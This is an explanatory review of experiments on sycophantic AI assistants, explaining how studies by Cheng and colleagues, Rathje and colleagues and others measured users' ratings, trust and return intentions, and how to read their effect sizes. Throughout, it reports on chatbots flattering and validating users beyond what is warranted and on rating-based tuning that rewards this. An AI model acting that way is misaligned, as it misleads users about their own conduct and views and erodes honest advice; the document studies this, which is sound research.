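# How users rate, trust and return to sycophantic and candid AI assistants

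## What the experiments compare and what they measure

A sycophantic AI assistant is a chatbot that agrees with, validates or praises its users more than the situation warrants. These chatbots use large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. Developers tune the models partly on human ratings of their replies, so if people rate agreeable replies higher, tuning will tend to produce more of them.

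Experiments disagree on whether sycophancy makes people trust an AI assistant more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants who considered a personal conflict rated a sycophantic assistant higher than a disapproving one, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) found that people who answered factual questions with a sycophantic assistant trusted it less than others trusted ordinary ChatGPT. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust rises with moderate validation and falls when validation becomes effusive.

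### Four replies to one message

Suppose a user writes that she cancelled on her brother an hour before his birthday dinner because she was tired. He has not answered her since, and she thinks he is overreacting. Here are four invented replies.

| Assistant | Reply |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | You're right, he is overreacting. You listened to your own limits, which takes real maturity, and a caring brother would respect that. |
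| Neutral | You needed rest, and he had planned a dinner. Some people would accept an hour's notice from someone worn out; others would feel let down. |
| Challenging | An hour is very short notice for a birthday dinner. He may be hurt rather than overreacting, and I think you owe him an apology. |
| Default (an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions) | It makes sense that you needed to rest, and his silence must sting. He may be disappointed. You could suggest another evening. |

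The sycophantic reply agrees with her on the substance and also praises her. A reply can do either alone. "An hour's notice was enough" agrees without praise, while "You clearly care about him, but he has reason to be hurt" praises without agreeing. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied the two separately, using a chatbot that either moved to the user's opinion of self-driving cars or kept to a balanced view, with or without compliments in each case.

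Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are justified, which an assistant can do while disagreeing with what they say. In the *Science* version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong and is told she did what was right for her.

Researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe several different behaviors. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and separated sycophancy toward a user's position from sycophancy toward the user as a person. The difference affects how models rank. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic among the models covered by one standard test, which checks whether a model gives way to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in another, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice.

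Agreement with a user who is right is not sycophantic. If the brother had told everyone that morning that they could drop out at the last minute, "you did nothing wrong" would be a sound judgment. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours, and treated agreement with accurate beliefs as a non-sycophantic item. The researchers gave unwarranted praise an average rating of 1.74 on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Yu and Rau also object to validation only when it is excessive.

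Judging a reply too agreeable requires a standard outside the conversation. For a factual question, that standard is the correct answer. Quarrels have no correct answer, so for their written scenarios Cheng and colleagues used votes from a Reddit forum whose members judge who is in the wrong. It is hard to see what the standard would be for a contested political opinion.

A candid assistant gives its own assessment even when the user will not like it, which differs from objecting because it was told to. The challenging reply above is candid if the assistant would reach the same verdict from the facts alone. For their live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instead told their candid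 assistant to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only for a genuine reason. Both assistants serve as the opposite of sycophancy in their studies, but a user could easily like one and resent the other.

### The assistant on the other side of the comparison

Every result in this literature is a difference between a sycophantic assistant and another assistant (the comparison condition), so it depends as much on the second as on the first. If users prefer a sycophantic reply to a challenging one, they may enjoy affirmation, or they may dislike criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral comparison for this reason, and gives all its assistants the same instructions on tone and format.

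Neutral replies are hard to produce because language models tend to affirm the user. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove validating phrases. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The woman in the example might read the neutral reply in the table that way, since it does not say she was wrong.

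The default chatbot is a useful comparison because people actually use it, but it changes over time and already tends to agree with users. Naveed and Fain tested their default chatbot on three sets of questions with two possible answers each, where 50 percent would mean no lean toward the user's stated view. It matched that view between 71.7 and 79.9 percent of the time. An experiment that compares a sycophantic assistant with a default one therefore compares high sycophancy with moderate sycophancy, and one would expect a small gap in ratings even if users like sycophancy a good deal.

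### What participants report and what they do

The studies also differ in what they count as a favourable evaluation. The table lists the main outcomes and one way to measure each.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | How good the response was | Cheng and colleagues: one question, scored 1 to 7 |
| Satisfaction | How content the user is with the conversation | Naveed and Fain: agreement with "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation", 1 to 5 |
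| Performance trust | Belief that the assistant is capable and reliable | Cheng and colleagues: four qualities (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous), 0 to 7 |
| Moral trust | Belief that the assistant is honest and has integrity | Cheng and colleagues: six qualities, among them truthful and genuine, 0 to 7 |
| Demonstrated trust | Choosing to use the assistant and following its answer | Carro: whether participants put the question to the assistant and adopted its answer |
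| Return intention | Stated likelihood of using the assistant again | Cheng and colleagues: likelihood of using it for similar questions, 1 to 7 |
| Actual return | Real later visits | Usage records of a deployed chatbot |
| Perceived authenticity | How sincere the assistant seems, as opposed to putting on a show to please | Sun and Wang: three statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere", scored in reverse, 1 to 7 |
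| Perceived sycophancy | How far users judge that the assistant tells them what they want to hear | Yu and Rau: six statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", 1 to 7 |

One person can reasonably rate a reply high on some of these measures and low on others. The woman with the angry brother might give the sycophantic reply 6 out of 7 for both satisfaction and return intention because it cheered her up, but only 3 for moral trust because she suspects it would have cheered up anybody.

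Carro found a sharper split between what participants said and what they did. Participants had to use the assistant on a first factual question and could choose whether to use it on two more. Among those in the sycophantic group who never learned the correct answers, sixteen used the assistant and followed it all three times. Fifteen of the sixteen then reported that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, so they trusted it by the behavioural measure but not by their own account. Carro points out that workers on a paid survey platform gain by finishing quickly, so some may have saved time by following an assistant they distrusted.

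Different parts of an assistant's manner can also affect its scores in opposite ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Their ratings of sycophancy fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, flattery with eagerness to please, and excitement. The more flattering a chatbot seemed, the less raters trusted it, the lower they rated its information and the less they intended to use it. Chatbots that seemed more excited scored higher on all three measures, and uncritical agreement had almost no relation to any of them. The links were modest (for trust, correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 with flattery in two samples, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The raters were also onlookers, and flattery may sound worse to someone it is not aimed at.

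Return intention is the outcome closest to a company's interests and perhaps the easiest to read too much into, since participants can say they would come back without having to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues went beyond stated intention in one study by having people choose which of three assistants they would most like to keep talking to. In another, they followed participants for three weeks, but they paid a bonus for attending every session, so attendance is weak evidence of the assistant's appeal.

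### How the experiments work

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign each participant to an assistant. This spreads people who already like chatbots, or who quarrel often, roughly equally across the groups. A later difference in ratings can then be attributed to the assistant.

In a between-subjects design, each participant encounters one assistant and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant encounters several, as in the free choice that Ibrahim and colleagues offered between unlabelled assistants in random order. People who see assistants side by side can compare them, so they may notice flattery they would have missed in a single conversation. They may also guess what the study is about. Most chatbot users are closer to the between-subjects case, since they rarely ask several assistants about the same quarrel.

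Researchers must also choose between written scenarios and live chat. In a scenario study, participants read about a dispute and a prepared reply. Everyone in a condition sees the same words, so it is easy to tell what caused a difference between conditions, but participants have to imagine being the person the assistant flatters. In live chat, participants discuss their own situations. Cheng and colleagues, for example, had them recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds. The stakes are more real, but researchers have less control because each conversation is different.

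Attention checks identify participants who are not reading. Yu and Rau, for example, asked a question about the content of each scenario and excluded people who got it wrong. Manipulation checks test whether participants perceived the difference that the researchers meant to create. The size of that perceived difference matters as well as whether the check succeeded. In the main study by Sun and Wang, participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for complimentary manner and the neutral one 4.81. The difference was statistically significant, so the check succeeded, but the study's findings about praise rest on a perceived difference of only 0.16 points.

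### How to read the numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people talk to a sycophantic assistant and 100 to a neutral one. Afterwards, they rate how likely they are to use their assistant again on a scale from 1 to 7. The sycophantic assistant averages 5.0 and the neutral one 4.5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 1.25 in both groups.

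The raw difference is half a point, as if half the people had given a rating one point higher. That is a twelfth of the range of a seven-point scale, but it would be a larger shift, an eighth of the range, on a five-point scale like the one Naveed and Fain use.

As a percentage change in the mean, the same result is 0.5 divided by 4.5, or 11 percent. This does not mean that 11 percent more people would return. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the answers were relabeled 0 to 6, the averages would be 4.0 and 3.5, and the same difference would be 14 percent. Cheng and colleagues report percentages of this kind, but their trust scale starts at 0 and their quality scale starts at 1, so their percentages for trust and quality are not strictly comparable.

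Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, which allows comparison across scales. Here it is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random user of the sycophantic assistant would give a higher score than a random user of the neutral one about 61 times in 100. With no difference between the assistants, it would be 50. The divisor can vary. For ratings that participants repeated over several weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of participants' averages. Averages usually vary less than single answers, so the same difference in points yields a larger d.

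A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much chance in the choice of participants could have affected the result. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true difference. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. With only 25 people in each group, the same averages would give an interval from about −0.2 to 1.2 points. This includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference, although their data would still be compatible with a true advantage of a whole point for the sycophantic assistant.

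## Advice on personal conflicts: the three experiments of Cheng and colleagues

Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI system for relationship advice, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite in their *Science* paper. Their three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, concerned such advice. In each experiment, some participants received a sycophantic reply and others received one that told them they were in the wrong. The sycophantic replies received better ratings and left participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise.

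The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their planned analyses on record before collecting the data. They numbered the experiments 2a, 2b and 3 because study 1 tested language models rather than people. In that study, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

### Written dilemmas with warm and machine-like replies

The 804 participants in study 2a each read one of four dilemmas, adapted from posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and imagined being the person who wrote it. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but the language model GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants did not know the forum's verdict.

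In one dilemma, the narrator's wife is six weeks pregnant. The couple spend Christmas at the home of the narrator's brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The narrator tells the parents and then the siblings about the pregnancy, the brother tells his wife, and she cries for the rest of the holiday.

The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own response, which found the narrator not at fault, called it natural to share joyful news and praised the narrator's care over the sister-in-law's loss. For the disapproving reply, the researchers had GPT-4o argue the forum's side in the same style. They then had the model rewrite both replies in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The four groups therefore received either a sycophantic or a disapproving reply, in either a warm or a machine-like style.

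The table gives the effect of sycophancy on each evaluation in all three experiments. The figures are differences in scale points between sycophantic and disapproving replies, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Evaluation | Study 2a: written dilemmas | Study 2b: human or AI label | Study 3: live chat | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating (1 to 7) | 0.64 [0.30, 0.97] | 0.90 [0.56, 1.25] | 0.46 [0.27, 0.66] | about 9 to 15 |
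| Performance trust (0 to 7) | 0.47 [0.14, 0.79] | 0.68 [0.33, 1.02] | 0.43 [0.23, 0.62] | 6 to 8 (2a and 3) |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 0.61 [0.23, 0.98] | 0.68 [0.26, 1.09] | 0.45 [0.22, 0.68] | 6 to 9 (2a and 3) |
| Return intention (1 to 7) | 0.83 [0.42, 1.23] | 0.96 [0.55, 1.38] | 0.61 [0.33, 0.88] | 13 (2a and 3) |

All twelve differences favour the sycophantic reply, and no interval includes zero. The differences remain significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, which is needed because each additional test increases the likelihood of a chance result. A second type of analysis, which does not assume that the step from 3 to 4 on a scale means as much as the step from 6 to 7, led to the same conclusions.

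The coefficients for study 2a give the gain from sycophancy for machine-like replies only, which was 0.83 points for return intention. Averaged over both styles, sycophancy raised return intention by about 0.54 points, or 13 percent.

The styles differed most clearly on moral trust. Cheng and colleagues report an interaction of −0.57 (interval −1.14 to 0.0), meaning that sycophancy added 0.57 points less moral trust when the replies were warm. Subtracting this from the gain of 0.61 leaves 0.04 points, so people who read warm replies thought the assistant about equally honest whether it disapproved of their behaviour or excused it. Most of the change came from the disapproving replies, for which moral trust was about 0.4 points higher in the warm version. The interval is wide and only just reaches zero, so the true reduction could be much smaller. Warmth also shrank the other three gains,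 but not significantly after the correction.

One explanation is that people give credit to a critic who seems to be on their side. Another is that the machine-like criticism was needlessly unkind. In the pregnancy dilemma, it called the narrator's actions "poorly thought out" and added that such insensitivity was probably why the sister-in-law was not close to the family. The warm version omitted this remark and acknowledged that the narrator had probably not meant to upset anyone. The rewriting therefore softened the reply's content as well as its tone, so some of the advantage of sycophancy in the machine-like style may come from people rating rude criticism lower.

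### The same replies under a human or an AI label

Study 2b, with 801 participants, reused the machine-like replies, all of which AI had generated. The researchers told half the participants that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI system. Because the wording was the same under both labels, any difference between the two groups' responses comes from what participants believed about the source.

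Participants rated the adviser higher on every measure when it was labelled human. The label added 0.64 points to the quality rating (0.30 to 0.99), 0.56 to performance trust (0.22 to 0.90), 1.09 to moral trust (0.71 to 1.47) and 0.67 to the intention to return (0.26 to 1.08). Sycophancy improved evaluations under both labels. People seem to reward a flattering adviser whether or not they think it is a machine, so mistaken ideas about AI cannot fully explain the effect.

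The two sets of coefficients also allow a comparison closer to a real choice, between a chatbot that takes your side and a person who tells you that you were wrong. If the effects of label and sycophancy simply add up, the disapproving human scores 1.09 points higher than the disapproving AI on moral trust, and the sycophantic AI scores 0.68 points higher. On return intention, the sycophantic AI has the larger gain, 0.96 points compared with 0.67 for the disapproving human. The intervals overlap a good deal, so this is only a hint that people may regard a critical friend as more honest and still take the next quarrel to the chatbot.

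### Live conversations about real conflicts

Study 3 replaced the imagined dilemmas with participants' own. The researchers described four kinds of dispute, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party, and accepted only people who had been through something "very similar". This excluded about half of the 1,713 people they recruited. The final 800 each discussed their conflict over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

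Both versions had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, so rudeness is a less likely explanation here than in study 2b. They were also told not to propose any action unless the user asked for one, which may have put the disapproving assistant at a disadvantage. Users who hear that they behaved badly probably want to know what to do next more than users who hear that they did nothing wrong.

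The gains were smaller than the coefficients from the written dilemmas, but they come from people with a stake in the matter. Return intention rose by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to about six in ten participants giving a rating one point higher. This was a 13 percent gain, which implies that the disapproving group averaged about 4.7 and the sycophantic group about 5.3, both above the scale's midpoint of 4.

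By the same arithmetic, the disapproving assistant scored 5 or slightly more out of 7 on quality and on both kinds of trust, including trust in its morality and honesty, even though it was instructed to find every user's conduct "morally unacceptable". Participants liked it somewhat less but did not reject it.

The width of the interval for return intention implies a standard deviation of about two points, which makes Cohen's d about 0.3. It is also close to 0.3 for the other three evaluations. At that size, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would give a higher score than a randomly chosen user of the disapproving one about 58 times in 100. The effect on any one person is modest, but a company that tunes a model on millions of ratings could easily detect it.

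The effect also shrank but remained after adjustment for participants' traits, including age, gender, personality and attitude to AI. The gain in return intention fell from 0.61 to 0.51, and the gain in performance trust fell from 0.43 to 0.30. The lower figures are not obviously better estimates, because participants reported their attitude to AI after the conversation. A pleasant chat could have improved that attitude, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

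### Whether participants noticed

Cheng and colleagues write that participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that participants called both kinds of assistant objective at the same rate, and says this suggests they could not tell when an assistant was being too agreeable.

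The evidence for this is limited. After the conversation, participants wrote a few sentences about their impressions. The researchers used a language model to find reflections that described the assistant as objective, unbiased or neutral, and these made up 7 percent of the reflections on the sycophantic assistant and 8 percent of those on the disapproving one. The rates are about equal, but more than nine in ten participants in each group did not describe the assistant this way. Since nobody had raised the subject, we cannot tell whether they thought it was objective.

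The Stanford account suggests that users don't notice sycophancy because models seldom tell them outright that they are right. In its example, a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model called his actions "unconventional" and traced them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. This may well explain why sycophancy goes unnoticed in everyday use, but it cannot explain the results of the written studies, where the sycophantic replies told readers plainly that they were not in the wrong.

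A simpler reason participants might trust a sycophantic assistant is that each of them talked to only one, and a single conversation doesn't show that the assistant would have agreed with anybody. The researchers told them this only after they had rated the assistant.

A follow-up experiment gave participants that information in advance. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same kind of sycophantic assistant. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation: a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

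The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The warning about sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, return intention by 0.15, and performance trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 each. Only the longest warning lowered the quality rating, by 0.14. In study 3, the sycophantic assistant scored roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher than the disapproving one on each of these measures except objectivity, which participants did not rate on a scale. Comparing separate experiments is rough, but the warning seems to have removed between a third and two thirds of the advantage in trust and return intention.

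This suggests that some of the trust depended on participants not knowing that the assistant was flattering them, since a warning would have had little effect on people who had already noticed. But participants who read the warning felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who did not. The warnings also did not make participants less sure that they were in the right.

### The exchange in *Science*

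In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the paper. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who wrote the letter, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect on trust and on willingness to make amends, but questions the human standard against which Cheng and colleagues judge the models. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes his argument that highly rated online comments and expert replies may be a poor guide to how people behave face to face, since humans are often sycophantic too.

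In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues grant that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judgments from strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect that kind of neutrality from AI. A second baseline of judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open how the models would compare with friends and relatives.

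Meng's objection applies mainly to study 1. It does not change the differences in the table, but it does affect how to describe them. If most friends would also have told the narrator of the pregnancy dilemma not to feel guilty, the sycophantic reply looks less like a peculiarity of AI and more like ordinary kindness, and the higher ratings are less surprising.

Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathic and less useful. In the part of the reply that Simanaitis quotes, Cheng and colleagues point to study 2a, where they separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style and found that style did not account for the effects. This fairly summarizes how sycophancy affected participants' views of their own conduct, but leaves out moral trust, where a warm style removed nearly all of the sycophantic assistant's advantage. That result is encouraging on Meng's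 point because it suggests that an assistant could disagree with users in a friendly way without seeming less honest.

A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain would like the results tested in more diverse samples and in other uses of chatbots. Cheng and colleagues caution that their findings probably reflect American social norms, and that people elsewhere may differ in how human they expect an assistant to seem.

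### A disapproving assistant as the comparison

These experiments compared sycophantic assistants only with disapproving ones. In study 3, the sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it resembled the chatbots people were already using. The unusual assistant was the one that always found fault. One could therefore describe the result, without assuming a taste for flattery, as ratings about 0.3 standard deviations lower for an assistant that condemned its users than for one that behaved much like an ordinary chatbot.

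Return intention averaged about 4.7 with the disapproving assistant and 5.3 with the sycophantic one. Without a neutral condition, the published data cannot show whether disapproval lowered return intention, affirmation raised it, or both. If a neutral assistant had averaged 5.3, disapproval would explain the whole difference, and a company could remove the sycophancy without lowering return intention. If it had averaged 4.7, the whole difference would be due to affirmation.

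Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often hear approval in neutral replies. This is a good reason when the aim is to measure how approval affects beliefs. It is a weaker reason when the outcome is a rating, because the question is then how much people like neutral replies, whatever they read into them. If users hear approval in a balanced answer, they might like it nearly as much as a sycophantic one. Later work gives some support to this idea. In Yu and Rau's experiment, participants trusted critical replies less than neutral ones, which suggests that criticism itself lowers trust.

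The disapproving assistant in study 3 was also a poor example of a candid one. The researchers had deliberately chosen types of conflict in which reasonable people could side with either party, so an assistant that blames the user every time will sometimes be wrong. The participants knew what had happened and could notice these mistakes. Some may have rated the assistant lower for bad judgment rather than for unwelcome honesty.

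The results from the written dilemmas partly answer this objection, because participants rated the disapproving replies lower even though those replies agreed with the forum's verdict. But participants had only the narrator's version of events and may have thought the forum's verdict too harsh. A better test would let the assistant reach its own verdict in each case, then compare ratings from users it supported with ratings from users it did not.

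The inference from ratings to behaviour is the least secure. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy "drives engagement", and their paper's title refers to dependence. Their evidence for both is participants' stated intention to return, given minutes after a single exchange. The experiments did not record whether anyone came back. No participant chose between the two assistants, so "preferred" here means that one group gave higher scores than another. A good mood at the end of a chat could raise the stated intention but fade before the next conflict. The effect could also grow with repeated use, as people get used to an adviser who never finds them at fault.

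## Political conversations: agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Users often come to political conversations with settled views, and reasonable people can take either side, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, most of whom discussed a political issue with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or had no special instructions. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

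The paper appeared in September 2025 on PsyArXiv, where psychologists post papers before peer review. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that it was still a preprint in January 2026. Naveed and Fain were still citing the first version in November 2026, so the original results appear to be the latest.

### The chatbots and the topics

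The first experiment, on gun control, had 1,083 participants in the United States. They rated how much they agreed with it and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave the same ratings again. The researchers also measured how much participants enjoyed the conversation and how biased they thought the chatbot was.

Each participant talked to one of four chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. The disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. The unprompted chatbot was the default GPT-4o, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

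The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 participants and a newer model, GPT-5. It covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and added a measure of engagement. The third experiment, with 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the unprompted chatbot and tested whether a chatbot's use of facts mattered.

Each sample had roughly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. This balance matters because language models may lean toward one party. If most participants were Democrats, a chatbot with a Democratic lean might argue more convincingly when it agreed with them than when it challenged them, and the results would confuse the effect of its sycophancy with the effect of its skill at arguing.

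The disagreeable chatbot was milder than the disapproving assistant in the personal conflicts, since it could question someone's view of gun control without implying that they were a bad person. The preference for sycophancy therefore extends to cases where the alternative doesn't condemn the user. However, the disagreeable chatbot still had to disagree with every participant, whatever they believed.

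### Preferred to what?

According to the abstract, people "consistently preferred and chose to interact with" sycophantic models over disagreeable ones. These choices are better evidence than a stated intention to return, which was all that Cheng and colleagues measured, but they were still made during a study. The abstract and press accounts give the direction of the results for enjoyment, further use and perceived bias, but no figures. It is therefore unclear whether the preference is larger or smaller than the advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations in the personal conflicts.

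The evidence suggests that people would rather talk to a chatbot that shares their politics than to one that disputes them. The abstract does not report a preference for the sycophantic chatbot over the unprompted one, so it is unclear whether a company would lose users by making an ordinary chatbot less agreeable.

The control group is a useful baseline for opinions but not for ratings. In Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the sycophantic chatbot increased the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points relative to the control group, and the disagreeable one reduced it by 2.28 points, so each accounts for about half of the gap between them. The same comparison makes little sense for enjoyment because the control group talked about dogs, which many people would rather discuss than gun control, whatever the chatbot's manner. The natural benchmark for ratings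 is the unprompted chatbot.

The researchers had expected the unprompted chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but they found no statistically significant increase. Iyer infers that the unprompted chatbot did not behave like a sycophantic one. That may be right, but the study could have missed a small increase. The result is also weak evidence about enjoyment, since people could like a chatbot that doesn't change their opinions.

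The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on relationship problems in which Hall and Hart assigned 438 people to a validating, a challenging or a default chatbot. People enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one. This result may not carry over to politics, because a default chatbot may be less agreeable about abortion than about someone's love life.

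People may enjoy sycophantic chatbots because these make them think better of themselves, but the evidence for such a boost is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral assistants over three weeks of personal advice and found no significant difference in how people rated themselves against the average person (0.06 standard deviations). Any boost to self-image seems to depend on the topic or on the chatbot used for comparison.

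### Why an agreeing chatbot looks unbiased

People who judged the disagreeable chatbot to be biased were correct, since it had instructions to challenge users whatever their views. But the sycophantic chatbot was just as one-sided, because it would have supported or opposed gun control depending on the user's view.

A likely explanation is that people judge bias by distance from their own view. Most of us believe our opinions follow from the facts, so a source that agrees with us seems factual and one that disagrees seems biased. Psychologists call this naive realism.

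Suppose positions on gun control run from −5 (no restrictions) to +5 (the strictest laws). Anna is at +3, Ben is at −3, and the evidence best supports 0. Each judges a chatbot's bias by how far its position is from their own.

| Chatbot | Position it takes with Anna | Position it takes with Ben | Bias that each perceives | Distance from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
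| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Disagreeable | −3 | +3 | 6 | 3 |

Anna and Ben both see the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which matches the pattern Rathje and colleagues found. Yet these two chatbots are equally far from the evidence. Only the balanced chatbot is accurate, but Anna and Ben both think it is more biased than the sycophantic one. Real people are surely less rigid, and many will recognise a fair summary of a view they reject. But to the extent that they judge bias by distance from their own opinion, a candid chatbot will look biased to anyone whose opinion the evidence does not support.

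Participants also had only one conversation each, as in the personal conflicts, so Anna never saw the most useful clue, which was the chatbot agreeing with Ben. In the conversations about personal conflicts, participants called both assistants objective about equally often, but they did so without being asked, whereas the political experiments measured perceived bias in everyone. People may also be quicker to suspect bias in politics, where accusations of it are common.

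The flattery was probably not hard to see. For their later studies, Rehani and colleagues used conversations that Rathje supplied, in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered a user or challenged the user's view on moral and personal topics, not political ones. Readers gave the sycophantic chatbots higher scores for uncritical agreement, flattery and excitement. These readers were onlookers, though, and may spot flattery more easily than its target does. Even if Anna noticed that a chatbot agreed with her on everything, she could still think it unbiased, because she would expect a well-informed source to agree with her.

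### What a trust score measures

Perceived bias affects trust even when the chatbot is accurate. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy. Each participant discussed the misconception with ChatGPT in three rounds. Some also received a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party.

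Warning people that a chatbot was against them reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. It also made the conversation 28 percent less effective at correcting the misconception than it was for people who saw a neutral message. People who saw the warning still learned from the chatbot.

The warning of hostile bias changed people's beliefs about which side the chatbot favored, but not the model's knowledge, so their trust depended partly on those beliefs. The experiment tested only this warning, so it does not show that agreement raises trust by a similar amount. But if people see a disagreeing chatbot as biased against them, they would probably trust it less for that reason, even when it is right.

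Users might therefore give a political chatbot a high trust score because it is accurate or because it tells each of them what they already think. In the model above, Anna and Ben would both probably trust the sycophantic chatbot most, although it contradicts itself from one conversation to the next.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a chatbot the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite views and checking whether the answers match. They could also report trust separately for users whose beliefs the chatbot had contradicted, since their trust is harder to earn by flattery.

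### Separating validation from facts

In a political conversation, a sycophantic chatbot validates users' views and supplies facts that support them. The third experiment tested which of these made people enjoy the conversation and which changed their minds.

The researchers split both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts about the topic and versions that only validated or disagreed. Here are invented replies to someone who wants stricter gun laws.

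| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | You're right to want stricter laws. Guns are the leading cause of death among American children and teenagers. | You're right to want stricter laws. It makes complete sense to care about people's safety. |
| Disagreeable | Would stricter laws help? Most prisoners who had a gun during their crime did not get it from a shop. | Would stricter laws help? They might punish careful owners for what other people do. |

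Both facts in the table are true. A chatbot can therefore present a one-sided case without saying anything false, and a user who checked each claim would find no errors.

Among the chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic one made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeable one did. Iyer reports no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove the effect on enjoyment.

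The design gives good reason to think that facts matter for opinions. The researchers decided which chatbots gave facts, so the result cannot be due to more persuadable people asking for more evidence. But finding a difference in one pair of chatbots and none in the other is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two chatbots with facts differed by 5 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 8, and the two without facts differed by 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5, only the first difference would be significant. But the gap between the two differences would be 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to 7, so chance could explain it. A stronger test would check whether adding facts significantly increases the difference between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots.

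The conclusion about enjoyment is harder to support. The experiment can show that people enjoy a sycophantic chatbot more than a disagreeable one even when neither gives any facts. But the sycophantic chatbot without facts validated users, took their side and spared them an argument, and any of these could have made the conversation more pleasant.

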